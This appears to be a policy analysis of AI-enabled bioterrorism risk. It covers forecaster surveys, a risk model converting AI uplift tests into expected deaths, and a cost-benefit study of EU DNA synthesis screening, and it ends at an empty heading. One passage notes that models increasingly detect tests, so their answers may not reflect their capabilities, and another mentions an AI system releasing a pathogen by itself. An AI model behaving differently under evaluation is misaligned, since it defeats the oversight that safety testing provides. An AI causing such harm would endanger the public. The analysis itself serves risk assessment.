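After they learned the result, 65 of the 77 respondents gave a new forecast. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, thirty left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The range of answers also narrowed, but respondents had seen one another's forecasts by then, so some may have moved closer to the group's view.

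Parry and colleagues asked respondents how the results of a repeat trial with newer models would change their risk estimates. The median estimate would rise to 0.7% if 25% of the LLM group succeeded against 5% of the internet group, and to 1.3% if half of participants succeeded. The earlier panel's estimate was 1.25% for a world in which half of non-experts could synthesise influenza, although the trial's tasks are only steps towards that. The two surveys therefore gave roughly similar estimates of the risk from a large uplift. Respondents did not expect a large uplift soon. Their median forecast for the LLM group's success rate was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

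### The 2022 tournament

Before these surveys, most discussions of the probability relied on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants, including 89 superforecasters and 14 experts on biological risk, tried to persuade one another. Williams describes the biological questions in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* The economist Matt Clancy, for example, used the tournament's forecasts to weigh the benefits of faster science against its dangers.

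| Effect of an engineered pathogen by 2100 | Superforecasters (median) | Biorisk experts (median) |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1% of humanity dies within five years | 4% | 10.25% |
| At least 10% of humanity dies within five years | 0.8% | 3% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 0.01% | 1% |

The superforecasters' and experts' estimates of the chance that engineered pathogens would cause a catastrophe, killing a tenth of humanity, differed by less than a factor of four, but their estimates of the chance of extinction differed by a factor of a hundred. Over months of argument during the tournament, the superforecasters cut their extinction estimate by about a factor of ten, while the experts raised theirs slightly. The two groups nearly agreed on the chance of a catastrophe from natural pathogens, with medians of 1% and 0.85%, so the experts were not simply more pessimistic about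 disease in general.

Much of the argument was about why anyone would use such a weapon. Many forecasters thought a pathogen is a poor weapon for most purposes because the attacker can't aim it, and that a state or terrorist group has easier ways to kill. Others replied that a state without nuclear weapons might want a pathogen as a deterrent, and that a few groups might want to kill indiscriminately. Forecasters also disagreed about how hard it would be to produce a pathogen both lethal and transmissible enough, though most teams expected technology to make this easier.

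The answers are not entirely consistent. The biorisk experts gave higher odds of the largest disasters, yet their median forecast for the number of biological attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero. The superforecasters expected 0.15 such attacks by states and 0.038 by others, a combined rate of about 0.7% a year. Williams suggests that forecasters may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular routes to disaster, or that experts had other routes in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen by itself. Experts could also expect most of the danger to come after 2050. Some may have entered the most likely number of attacks, which is zero on almost any view, instead of the average that the question called for.

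Earlier estimates are no more reliable. An informal poll of participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford put the chance of an engineered pandemic killing more than a billion people by 2100 at 10%, and the chance of one causing human extinction at 2%. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* repeats the first figure. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* uses the second but calls such estimates "likely highly subjective and unreliable", partly because the organisers did not adjust for who chose to answer.

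### From probabilities to expected deaths

Expected deaths, like any expected loss, need an average severity as well as a probability, and the 2025 study supplies only the probability. Its question sets a floor of 100,000 deaths, so the most that follows from the baseline is a minimum:

**0.3% × 100,000 = 300 expected deaths a year**

At 1.5%, the minimum is 1,500 deaths a year, so the AI scenario adds at least 1,200 to the baseline of 300. About 300 people die when a large airliner crashes. A government is unlikely to reorganise an industry to prevent a small fraction of that number of deaths a year, so the case for acting depends on how far the average epidemic's death toll would exceed the minimum assumed here.

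The table below uses two higher averages. The first is 2.5 million deaths, the central figure in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) for an epidemic started by a lone attacker, with a range of 100,000 to 10 million. The second is 22.1 million deaths, the WHO's figure for excess deaths from COVID-19.

| Annual probability | Average of 100,000 deaths (the floor) | Average of 2.5 million deaths | Average of 22.1 million deaths |
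|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 300 | 7,500 | 66,300 |
| 0.4% | 400 | 10,000 | 88,400 |
| 1.25% | 1,250 | 31,250 | 276,000 |
| 1.5% | 1,500 | 37,500 | 332,000 |

Severity affects expected deaths much more than probability does, although the institute's respondents focused on probability. Raising the probability from the baseline to the 1.5% forecast multiplies expected deaths by five, while raising the death toll from the minimum to that of COVID-19 multiplies them by 221.

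The average death toll is also hard to judge by imagining a typical epidemic. Suppose that nine out of ten such epidemics kill 200,000 people and the tenth kills 20 million. The average is then 2.18 million deaths, and more than 90% of the expected deaths come from the one large epidemic. Multiplying the 0.3% annual probability by the typical toll gives 600 expected deaths a year, instead of the correct 6,540.

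The tournament's participants did estimate severity, and their forecasts imply far higher totals. The superforecasters gave a 3.2% chance of losing between 1% and 10% of humanity by 2100. At the minimum of 80 million deaths, that is 2.6 million expected deaths. A further 0.79% chance of losing at least 800 million people adds 6.3 million, and the 0.01% chance of extinction adds 0.8 million. These total 9.7 million, or about 124,000 a year until 2100. The same calculation with the experts' medians gives 1.3 million a year, nearly four fifths of it from extinction.

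The superforecasters' 4% by 2100, or about 0.05% a year, implies over 400 times as many expected deaths as the 2025 baseline does at its floor. This calculation mixes medians from different stages of the tournament. It also spreads the risk over the whole century, though that risk may depend on technology nobody has yet, so it should not be used as an estimate for 2028. But it does show that "0.3% a year" means little unless the severity of the event is also specified.

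If each death is valued at $14.2 million, 100,000 deaths cost $1.4 trillion. At the income-scaled value of $2.4 million, they cost $240 billion. Both are well below the $10 trillion loss in the first worked example. Anyone who pairs the 0.3% forecast with a loss the size of COVID-19's is assuming that the average epidemic in the question is about that large, which the respondents did not say.

### How far to trust forecasts of rare events

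A year without such an epidemic would do little to show which forecast is more accurate. The chance that 2028 passes without one is 99.7% under the baseline forecast and 98.5% under the 1.5% forecast, so that outcome would favour the baseline by a factor of only 1.01. By the usual statistical standard, it would take about two centuries without such an epidemic to reject the higher forecast.

Forecasters can use the historical record as a starting point, but Williams reports that those in the tournament disagreed about whether to count suspected laboratory escapes or only confirmed ones. Many virologists suspect that the influenza pandemic of 1977, which killed several hundred thousand people, began with a vaccine trial or a laboratory accident. Counting it gives one human-caused epidemic in about eighty years, or 1.25% a year, and adding COVID-19 would double that rate. If neither counts,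 the record contains no such event. On this evidence, the 0.3% figure is a compromise, and reasonable people could defend one several times higher or lower.

Two related questions have already resolved, providing a check on the forecasters' accuracy. LLMs passed the virology test years earlier than forecasters expected, but helped novices in the laboratory much less than expected. The first error makes the threat look too distant and the second makes it look too close, so either one cited alone could be used to argue that the panels are biased in that direction.

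The laboratory trial also gives some reason to prefer superforecasters. Their median forecasts for the trial's two groups were 8% and 16%, against 30% and 40% from the virologists, though Parry and colleagues found that the differences between groups of forecasters were not statistically significant. The 15 most accurate respondents, ten of them superforecasters, put the annual risk of an outbreak at 0.18% before the result and 0.10% after it. These estimates are lower than the full panel's but of the same order of magnitude. Correctly forecasting a trial of novices is also weak evidence that someone can forecast what terrorists will do.

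*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) compared predictions that 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public made in April 2020 about the pandemic's effects by the end of that year. The experts were more accurate, even than the most numerate laypeople, but they still substantially underestimated how bad it would get. The pandemic was already under way and new data arrived every day, whereas forecasters of engineered epidemics have much less evidence to use.

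Critics also question how the experts were selected. Only seven biorisk experts answered the tournament's last survey, so the 1% estimate for extinction is the median of seven answers. When a reader asked whether the organisers had mainly reached people who already feared catastrophe, Williams and the institute agreed that this was likely. They had recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk, and they edited the post to warn that the sample is unrepresentative. The 2025 panel was larger and included many laboratory biologists, but people who attend AI-biosecurity workshops are still more likely than most to think the subject important. The best reply to this objection is that superforecasters gave similar answers, although both groups could be making the same mistake.

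Josh Rosenberg, who runs the institute, defended the study more modestly, telling TIME that "near-term AI capabilities could meaningfully increase the risk of a human-caused epidemic". The fivefold increase may well be more reliable than the 0.3% baseline, because a respondent who misjudges the general level of risk will probably get both answers wrong by a similar factor, and dividing one by the other cancels the error. A cost-benefit calculation uses the difference between the two answers, so the error remains. If every answer were ten times too high, AI would still multiply the risk by five, but it would add 0.12 percentage points a year instead of the 1.2 the study implies, and a safeguard against it would be worth a tenth as much.

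## A risk model that turns AI test results into expected deaths

AI companies test whether their models can help people with dangerous biology, but a test score does not show how many people are likely to die. Righetti, a researcher at the AI policy non-profit GovAI, built a risk model that converts test scores into expected deaths. He estimates six quantities and multiplies them, whereas people in forecasting surveys estimate the annual probability of an epidemic in a single step. Readers who doubt his answer can therefore see which quantity they disagree with.

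The model covers only epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people within three years and are started by one to five people acting without direction from a terrorist organisation or a state. Righetti compares today's risk with the risk in a scenario where AI systems have passed two tests and nobody has added safeguards. In one test, a randomised trial, AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who can produce a virus as complex as influenza within three months. In the other, a panel of judges rates AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory.

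### The six quantities

**expected deaths a year = people × laboratory success × practical success × attempt rate × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic**

"People" means those with the education and money to try. The attempt rate counts those who put in at least a month of work in a given year. Laboratory success is the share of these people who could produce a known virus, and practical success is the share of those who would also overcome the obstacles outside the laboratory. These four quantities differ between three groups.

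| | Doctorate in laboratory biology | Science graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success, today | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Laboratory success, with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Practical success | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts per million people a year, today | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Attempts per million people a year, with AI | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

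For every group, the chance that a release becomes an epidemic is 20%, and an epidemic kills 2.5 million people on average. One of Righetti's tables labels practical success as the share of attackers who would be caught, but his totals can be reproduced only if it is the share who would not be caught.

The evidence is best for the number of people able to make an attempt and for deaths per epidemic. American universities award about 3,000 relevant doctorates and 438,000 science bachelor's degrees a year. The model multiplies these figures by the number of past graduating years, removes people who could not afford an attempt, and scales the result up to the world. It bases deaths per epidemic on the history of natural epidemics, with a 90% interval of 100,000 to 10 million. COVID-19's 22.1 million excess deaths are above that range.

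Experts disagree sharply about how likely attackers are to succeed in the laboratory. In an earlier assessment, twelve experts gave highly skilled people a 55–75% chance and novices 0–5%. The median answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey imply 11% for people with doctorates and 1% for science graduates. Righetti also accounts for attackers who give up. He expects 32% of those willing to work for a month to last three months, and 8% to last a year. An AI system that helped only the most patient attackers would therefore change little.

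To estimate the chance of practical success, he looked at past attempts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Of 581 attempts in one database, 45% succeeded, but only 10 of the 48 by individuals seeking biological agents did. He then adjusted the estimate upwards, because anyone who had succeeded in the laboratory would be unusually capable. He writes that he raised the figure for novices to 50%, but his tables use 26%. If the tables used 50%, the annual probability of an epidemic would be about 0.2% today and 2% with AI, nearly double his published figure for the AI scenario.

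The evidence for the attempt rate is much weaker. Case studies suggested about 0.01 attempts per million science graduates a year. Attempts to assassinate American presidents, which he used as a loose comparison, come to about 0.1 per million. Survey respondents gave rates between 1 and 100 per million for people with doctorates, but he thought some of these answers were unreasonable and treated them as an upper limit. Public records may also miss most cases. They show about 0.3 incidents a year in the United States involving the toxin ricin, but some specialists told him that the true number of people with the intention is above ten.

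He estimated the chance of an epidemic by multiplying 40%, 50% and 80%, which gives 16%, and then settled on 20%. He published little of the reasoning because it is sensitive.

### The results, and where the increase comes from

Righetti ran simulations that drew each quantity from a range. Eleven reviewers then gave their own estimates. The brackets show 90% intervals.

| | Today | With AI |
|---|---|---|
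| People able to carry out an attack | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.87 million) |
| Annual probability of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Reviewers' median probability | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Reviewers' median deaths a year | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

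The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the probability rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that are less likely to try. Using the central values, people with doctorates account for about three quarters of the risk today, while science graduates account for 60% of the risk with AI.

A successful trial would confirm only part of this increase. Multiplying the central values in the first table gives 0.16% today and 1.14% with AI. These figures are close to the simulated results, so we can change the values one at a time.

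| Change, added in order | Annual probability |
|---|---|
| None (today) | 0.16% |
| Science graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| Laboratory success rises in the other two groups | 0.69% |
| Science graduates and other people become twice as likely to try | 1.14% |

The trial would measure only the improvement among science graduates, which accounts for about a third of the added risk. Nearly half comes from assuming that more people would try if they expected to succeed. That assumption is reasonable, but no laboratory trial can test it, and one reviewer rejected a similar adjustment as too speculative. The test of attack plans adds nothing to the total. Righetti left practical success unchanged because he expected AI's help to offset the lower ability of the people who would now get that far.

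In a further scenario, AI also helps to find more dangerous viruses. The probability rises only to 1.3%, but expected deaths reach 52,000 a year, mainly because the average epidemic kills 10 million people instead of 2.5 million.

Righetti values the increase from 2,000 to 14,000 deaths a year at about $100 billion. He used $8.75 million per death, from American government guidance, which gives $105 billion before rounding. Lost output would add another $0.57 million per death, or about $7 billion. His appendix also lists $3 million as a preferred value for deaths worldwide. At that value, the added damage is $36 billion, well short of the $100 billion that he takes as the line for "severe harm" in OpenAI's safety framework. His summary on the GovAI website gives different figures, with a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, about 10,000 deaths and $120 billion.

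He concludes that a risk of this size "demands action, but not overreaction". He favours targeted safeguards and compares them to seatbelts, which made cars safer without banning them.

### Why the mean matters

Multiplying an annual probability of 0.15% by an average of 2.5 million deaths gives 3,750 expected deaths a year, but Righetti reports 2,000. He calls 2,000 the median when he discusses how his simulation results vary, whereas the 2.5 million is a mean. If deaths per epidemic follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail, an interval of 100,000 to 10 million implies a median of 1 million and a mean of 2.7 million. Multiplying 0.15% by that median gives 1,500, which is much closer to his result.

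The headline therefore calls a median "expected deaths", although an expected loss is a mean. In an example he gave his reviewers, an attack has a 50% chance of killing 10,000 people, a 40% chance of killing 100,000 and a 10% chance of killing 10 million. The median is no more than 100,000, but the mean is 1.045 million (his instructions give 1.4 million, an arithmetic error), and 96% of it comes from the worst case. A government that planned for the median would ignore nearly all the deaths that a safeguard could prevent.

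The published intervals allow a rough estimate of the missing means. For a lognormal distribution:

**σ = ln(upper limit ÷ lower limit) ÷ 3.29**

**mean = median × exp(σ² ÷ 2)**

Today's interval of 146 to 35,000 deaths gives σ = 1.67, so the mean is about four times the median, or 8,000 deaths a year. The same calculation for the AI scenario gives about 58,000. Using these means, AI adds 50,000 expected deaths a year instead of 12,000. Valued at $8.75 million each, those 50,000 deaths come to about $440 billion.

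A loss ratio should also use the mean, because its numerator contains the average loss if the event happens. Using the median epidemic of 1 million deaths would make that loss about 2.7 times too small and the action threshold too high by the same factor. A government would then reject some measures worth buying.

A fair objection to using the mean is that it depends most on the worst epidemics, where the evidence is thinnest. Most of the sources Righetti compared put the average epidemic at between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths. Without epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the range falls to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. The median is less sensitive to guesses about these epidemics, but using it gives the worst cases almost no weight. Decision-makers would do better to calculate the mean with and without the most extreme epidemics and see whether their decision changes.

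### What the reviewers thought

Six of the eleven reviewers were experts on biological threats or related fields, and five were superforecasters. Righetti chose experts who had published different views, and asked everyone to spend about five hours on the task. The reviewers' medians were close to his for today's risk and lower for the AI scenario. The six experts expected the smallest effect. Their median for annual deaths rose by 2,000, from 5,000 today to 7,000 in the AI scenario, while Righetti's estimate rose by 12,000.

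This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the reviewers read his draft and reasoning before giving their own numbers, which probably pulled them towards his. Individual answers also varied widely, and in several cases two people's 90% intervals did not overlap. The reviewers' intervals were wider for questions further from the data, increasing from roughly a tenfold range for the number of people to a thousandfold range for deaths.

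He also compares his 0.15% with the 0.3% median baseline in the 2025 survey, which covered accidents and larger groups as well as lone attackers. He did not know that median when he made his estimate, but he had used other answers from the same survey to set several of his inputs, so the two results are not independent.

The reviewers gave reasons the model's estimates could be too high or too low. Several doubted that practical success could be separated from laboratory success. One could not see AI solving a lone attacker's technical problems, while another thought its effect might be larger than most people believe. Righetti warned the reviewers that people tend to underestimate an event's probability when they split it into many steps, because they forget that someone who passes one step is more likely to pass the next.

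### The inputs that matter most

The model multiplies its inputs, so making any one of them ten times larger for every group makes expected deaths ten times larger. The inputs with the widest ranges therefore matter most. The table shows the ranges for people with doctorates, who account for most of today's risk.

| Quantity | 90% interval | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| People | 40,000–400,000 | 10 |
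| Laboratory success | 5–50% | 10 |
| Practical success | 40–100% | 2.5 |
| Attempts per million people a year | 0.03–3 | 100 |
| Chance of an epidemic | 10–40% | 4 |
| Deaths per epidemic | 100,000–10 million | 100 |

Most of the uncertainty in expected deaths comes from the attempt rate and deaths per epidemic, and tests of AI models provide no direct evidence on either. Even a perfect measurement of laboratory success would leave expected deaths uncertain by a factor of hundreds. Righetti suggests that governments with access to private intelligence may be able to narrow the estimate of the attempt rate, though he expects this to remain difficult.

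The inputs also amplify one another's effects. In the model, raising laboratory success among science graduates to 10% alone left expected deaths below 10,000 a year. Raising only their attempt rate, to one per million, left expected deaths below 33,000 a year. Making both changes raised expected deaths above 100,000 a year.

These totals exclude attacks by states and larger organised groups, and attacks with agents that do not spread from person to person. The model would not count the 2001 anthrax letters or Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons before its 1995 nerve gas attack in Tokyo. Most attacks with non-spreading agents kill few people, but the American government estimated in 1993 that one very large anthrax attack could kill between 130,000 and 3 million. Righetti concentrates on lone attackers because they are the least able to succeed today and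 so have the most to gain from AI. He describes his result as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI at a given level of capability. However, the scenario assumes no safeguards, so it overstates the lone-attacker risk from an AI model with effective safeguards.

### Has AI passed the test?

The best evidence comes from Active Site's trial of mid-2025 models with 153 novices, which Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. The AI group did no better than the internet group, with a success rate of 5.2% compared with 6.6%.

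The trial could have missed a small benefit by chance, but probably not one of 10 percentage points. A standard calculation gives a 95% interval for AI's effect that runs from 10 points worse to 7 points better. The trial was also easier than the one in Righetti's scenario, where participants must produce a complete virus. If AI did not help novices with the basic steps, it probably would not have helped many of them complete the whole process.

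Hong and colleagues also combined the results for individual tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If that advantage applied independently to each of three tasks, the chance of completing all three would rise from 6.6% to 18%, an increase larger than the 10-point trigger. The participants' actual results showed no such rise. The interval also includes no effect, so the estimate is better treated as a reason to run a larger trial than as evidence of danger.

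The trial that Righetti specifies could also easily be too small to detect the effect it was designed to find. It has 100 participants, probably about 50 with AI and 50 without, so an increase from 1% to 11% would mean about five or six successes with AI and one or none without it. Five successes against none would just miss the usual standard for statistical significance. Righetti does ask for a second group to replicate the result, which would help.

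AI developers have tested newer models than those in the trial, mostly without putting novices in a laboratory. They publish the results in system cards, the safety documents released with a model. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes several. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.2 was "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. In February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which it called its strongest biology model so far. Anthropic applied its AI Safety Level 3 protections and judged that the model did not need Level 4, a stricter level that the company had not yet defined.

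Google and Anthropic also asked experts to seek help with biological threats from Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.6. According to Transformer, models generally sped up experts' research but confused novices by flattering them, leaving out detail and showing poor strategic judgement. Righetti's model gives a much smaller increase in risk if AI helps only experts. If AI doubled laboratory success among people with doctorates and helped nobody else, the annual probability would rise from 0.16% to 0.28%, about an eighth of the increase in the full scenario.

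These findings are hard to use as inputs. Anthropic wrote in the Opus 4.6 card that it was unsure how uplift in an evaluation translates into real-world uplift and had a limited understanding of who might attack. Models can also increasingly detect tests, so their answers may not reflect what they can do. Both companies have released more capable models since, and no laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published. The existing trial is good evidence that mid-2025 systems were below the trigger, but it cannot show whether current ones are.

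### The sceptics' case

Some researchers think the evidence is too weak to support this kind of modelling. Peppin and colleagues argued this in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), which reviewed research on chatbots that supply information and on specialised biological design tools. They found the studies immature and often speculative, and concluded that the AI systems of the time posed no immediate risk. They asked researchers to set out a sound account of how AI could cause harm and then test it rigorously.

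History also supports the sceptics. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine each year, yet almost none of the recipients become attackers. Something other than a lack of knowledge may be holding attackers back, in which case giving them more knowledge would help them little.

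Righetti's attempt rates are vulnerable to this criticism. They imply 2.6 serious attempts a year worldwide across his three groups, or about 85 between 1993 and 2024, nearly all of them failures. He finds 13 cases of people pursuing any biological agent over that period in the database he uses, and a broader count gives 48 attempts by individuals. He suggests that unrecorded plots may explain the gap, but nobody can check that from public data. The gap matters more for the AI scenario, which depends mainly on science graduates, than for today's estimate. Most of the risk in today's estimate comes from people with doctorates, who account for only one of the implied attempts every 22 years.

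Experts using similar models have also reached very different conclusions on other subjects, and he cites Bunn (2006) and Mueller (2009) on nuclear terrorism as an example. He found few earlier attempts to turn AI test results into risk estimates, one of them by Murray and colleagues (2025), so there is little to compare his numbers with.

The main reply is that a decision-maker can't avoid making these assumptions. A company that releases an AI model without restrictions is acting as if the added risk is small, whether or not it has written down a number. The risk model also does part of what Peppin and colleagues asked for, because it sets out a route to harm and specifies a trial result that would change the estimate. A similar trial by Hong and colleagues supported the sceptics' view of novices but did not settle the question for trained biologists. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer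 interviewed were more worried about sophisticated attackers than about novices.

The AI scenario's 1.05% applies only if AI has passed both tests, so the sceptics are right that the scenario is not a forecast. A developer deciding whether to restrict a model should multiply the 0.9 percentage points that AI adds by the chance that the model has passed both tests. If that chance is 10%, AI adds 0.09 points to the annual risk. If a new trial raised the chance to 50%, AI would add 0.45 points, and restrictions costing five times as much could be justified.

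## Cost-benefit studies of DNA synthesis screening

Righetti's risk model estimates expected deaths but not the cost of preventing them. For synthesis screening, economists have estimated both costs and benefits. The most detailed attempt, RAND Europe's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026), finds that a law requiring every seller in the EU to screen would avoid about €6 in losses for every €1 spent. That ratio depends heavily on one forecast of pandemic risk, and a different interpretation of the forecast can reduce the avoided losses to about €2 or less per €1 spent.

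### How the model works

The study compares three policies with current practice, in which many large sellers screen voluntarily and others do not. Under the voluntary policy, the EU would publish a code of conduct. Under the conditional policy, researchers with EU grants would have to buy from sellers that screen. The mandatory policy would apply to all sellers and professional buyers. For each policy, the study counts only the costs and benefits of screening beyond what companies already do.

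The model covers ten years, discounts future costs and benefits at 4% a year and has more than 200 inputs, such as the size of the market, the staff time needed to check an order and the probability of a pandemic. A spreadsheet draws a value for each uncertain input from its range, calculates the policy's expected costs and benefits, and repeats this 1,000 times. RAND Europe reports the mean result and the range containing the middle 90% of results. When the team reran the simulation with new random numbers, individual estimates changed by 5–10%.

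Benefits come from preventing four kinds of event:

- pandemics on the scale of COVID-19 or the 1918 influenza;
- diseases that spread around the world with smaller effects, as mpox did;
- serious disruption to farming and food production;
- attacks or accidents involving agents that do not spread from person to person.

For each kind, the team multiplied the annual probability by the total harm, including lost quality-adjusted life years. They then estimated how much of this risk comes from orders placed in the EU and how much of that share each policy would remove. They also counted the research that would be lost if a disaster turned the public against biotechnology.

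About half of the risk in the model comes from accidents and half from attacks. Laboratories approved to handle dangerous pathogens account for about half of the accident risk, which screening would not reduce because these laboratories could still buy what they need. The model assumes that screening would prevent nearly all the other accident risk. The mandatory policy would stop 35% of attacks (interval 23% to 49%). Most of the other attacks would succeed because an EU law has limited reach over sellers elsewhere.

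### What a mandatory law would cost and save

These are the study's annual averages over the ten years.

| Mandatory policy | € million a year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| EU administration | 1.5 | 0.8–2.6 |
| Enforcement by member states | 17 | 10–27 |
| Researchers' compliance | 69 | 28–133 |
| Sellers' screening | 270 | 30–870 |
| Lost research | 310 | 10–1,080 |
| **Total cost** | **660** | **150–1,710** |
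| Fewer accidents | 1,800 | 100–7,200 |
| Fewer attacks | 2,300 | 100–8,300 |
| **Total benefit** | **4,100** | **300–14,800** |
| **Net benefit** | **3,500** | **−400 to 14,000** |

Less than 3% of the cost would appear in public budgets, so a finance ministry that counted only its own spending would underestimate C by a factor of about 35.

Software does most of the checking cheaply, but sellers spend much more when a person has to review a flagged order. RAND Europe assumes €100 for each check on a customer's legitimacy, although some companies now quote $20. It also assumes that a legal duty to screen adds roughly one to three times the direct cost of screening, through legal review, monitoring and lost productivity. That multiplier comes from a Canadian government study of regulation in general, so it may not fit this industry well.

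Lost research is the largest cost and the hardest to estimate. Wrongly rejected orders would add little to it, since the team expects sellers to flag between 0.5% and 4% of orders and to release at least 95% of those after review. More research is lost when researchers order less because of higher prices or inconvenience, or move their work abroad. The team estimates this loss at 0.6% of orders and values each lost order at €1,000, with an interval of €100 to €3,100.

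The 0.6% looks cautious compared with the price increase. If sellers passed on all their costs, ordering synthetic DNA and RNA would become about 20% more expensive, but these orders usually make up less than 1% of a research budget, so the cost of research as a whole would rise by at most 0.2%. But the team had little evidence about how people would react. Outside the European Commission, they interviewed three sellers, one university user and one screening expert. They also left out most long-term effects on innovation. If lost research cost five times as much as they estimate, the total cost would be €1.9 billion a year and each euro of cost would avoid €2.20 in losses.

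About 7% of the simulations produced a negative net benefit, mostly those that drew a low probability of a pandemic. Each simulation averages over the years in which a pandemic happens and the much larger number in which none does, so the 7% measures uncertainty about that average. It does not mean that the law has a 93% chance of preventing more harm than it costs.

The law is very unlikely to prevent a pandemic. Nearly all its estimated benefit comes from the small chance of preventing a COVID-sized event, which would cost the EU €12–28 trillion in the model. An average benefit of €4.1 billion a year therefore corresponds to about a 0.02% chance of preventing such an event each year, or one in 500 over the decade. The law would cost the EU €6.6 billion. Even if every number in the study is correct, the law will almost certainly look like an overreaction in 2036, although it would have been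 worth the cost.

From the same figures, r, the risk reduction share, is about 1.5%. In the model, the chance of a COVID-sized pandemic in 2027 is 1%, so at €20 trillion per event the EU's expected loss is €200 billion. The law's estimated benefit that year is €2.9 billion, or about 1.5% of that loss. The 35% applies only to the attacks that an EU screening law could affect, so multiplying the whole expected loss by 35% would overstate the benefit more than twentyfold.

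### An average that is really the last year

The study's summary gives the mandatory policy's average annual net benefit as €4.6 billion, but in the detailed results that is the figure for 2036, the final year, when the market is largest. The ten-year average is €3.5 billion, so the summary's figure is about 30% too high. Its figures for the other two policies also match those for 2036. The error has less effect on the ratio of benefits to costs, which is 5.6 for 2036 and 6.2 for the average, because costs grow along with benefits.

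| Policy | Average cost (€m) | Average benefit (€m) | Average net benefit (€m) | Headline net benefit (€m) | Benefit per €1 | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | 38 | 180 | 140 | 193 | €4.70 | 1% |
| Conditional | 140 | 920 | 780 | 1,100 | €6.60 | 6% |
| Mandatory | 660 | 4,100 | 3,500 | 4,600 | €6.20 | 35% |

The conditional policy has the best ratio of benefits to costs, but this is a poor reason to prefer it, because moving to the mandatory policy costs another €520 million a year and avoids another €3.2 billion in losses, or about €6 for each additional euro. This step also accounts for most of the reduction in attacks. An attacker needs only one seller that does not screen, so extra coverage does little until few such sellers are left.

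### How the 2025 forecast enters the model

RAND Europe takes its probability of a large pandemic from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, where the median forecast was 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if an AI model passed the virology test. From this, RAND Europe derives a 1.5% annual probability, "at current levels of AI capability", of an event causing roughly the harm of COVID-19. It then uses 1% for 2027 and raises that figure as the synthesis market grows.

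One problem is that a conditional forecast is used as an estimate of present risk. AI models have since passed the test, but the institute's later panel still gave a median of 0.3%. Using 1% instead of 0.3% multiplies the estimated benefit of preventing large pandemics by 3.3.

The assumed size of the epidemic changes the estimated benefit even more. The survey asked about epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths, far fewer than COVID-19 caused. If harm is proportional to deaths, treating Righetti's average epidemic, which kills 2.5 million people, as if it were the size of COVID-19 multiplies the benefit by almost nine. The true factor is probably smaller, because governments might close schools and businesses before they knew how deadly the disease was. Righetti's average also excludes accidents and attacks by states, which could be worse or milder.

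The study's methods annex explains how the model multiplies probability by harm, but it gives no reason for either reading of the survey.

The table below shows how the results for the mandatory policy change when only these two inputs vary. It gives ranges because the study's published results are inconsistent. The sensitivity analysis implies that COVID-sized pandemics account for about 96% of the benefit, while the break-even values imply about 87%.

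| Annual probability | Average size of the event | Annual benefit (€ billion) | Benefit per €1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (as published) | COVID-sized | 4.1 | €6.20 |
| 1.5% | COVID-sized | 5.9–6.1 | €8.90–9.20 |
| 0.3% | COVID-sized | 1.3–1.6 | €2.00–2.40 |
| 1% | 2.5 million deaths | 0.6–0.9 | €0.90–1.40 |
| 0.3% | 2.5 million deaths | 0.3–0.7 | €0.50–1.00 |

With the lower probability alone, the law's benefits are still twice its costs. With a smaller average epidemic, they roughly equal its costs, and with both changes they are probably lower. The study describes its benefit estimates as conservative, but that is hard to accept for the most important input.

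The 1% figure has a stronger defence than the one the study offers. The later panel's mean forecast could be close to 1%, and the mean is a better guide to expected losses than the median. The simulations also include many low probabilities. The study gives the 2027 probability as a lognormal distribution with 1% and 1.5% in brackets. These are most likely the mean and standard deviation, since the annex says the model takes lognormal inputs in that form. If so, half of the simulations use a probability below 0.56% and more than a quarter use one below 0.3%. Neither point supports the model's assumption about severity, under which every large pandemic costs at least about €12 trillion.

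A government deciding whether to require screening should count the full €4.1 billion in benefits. An assessment of screening as a defence against attacks alone should exclude the €1.8 billion attributed to accidents, which lowers the benefit-cost ratio from 6.2 to 3.5. The ratio for AI-enabled attacks would be lower still, because some attackers would have tried without AI.

### The UK study it was built on

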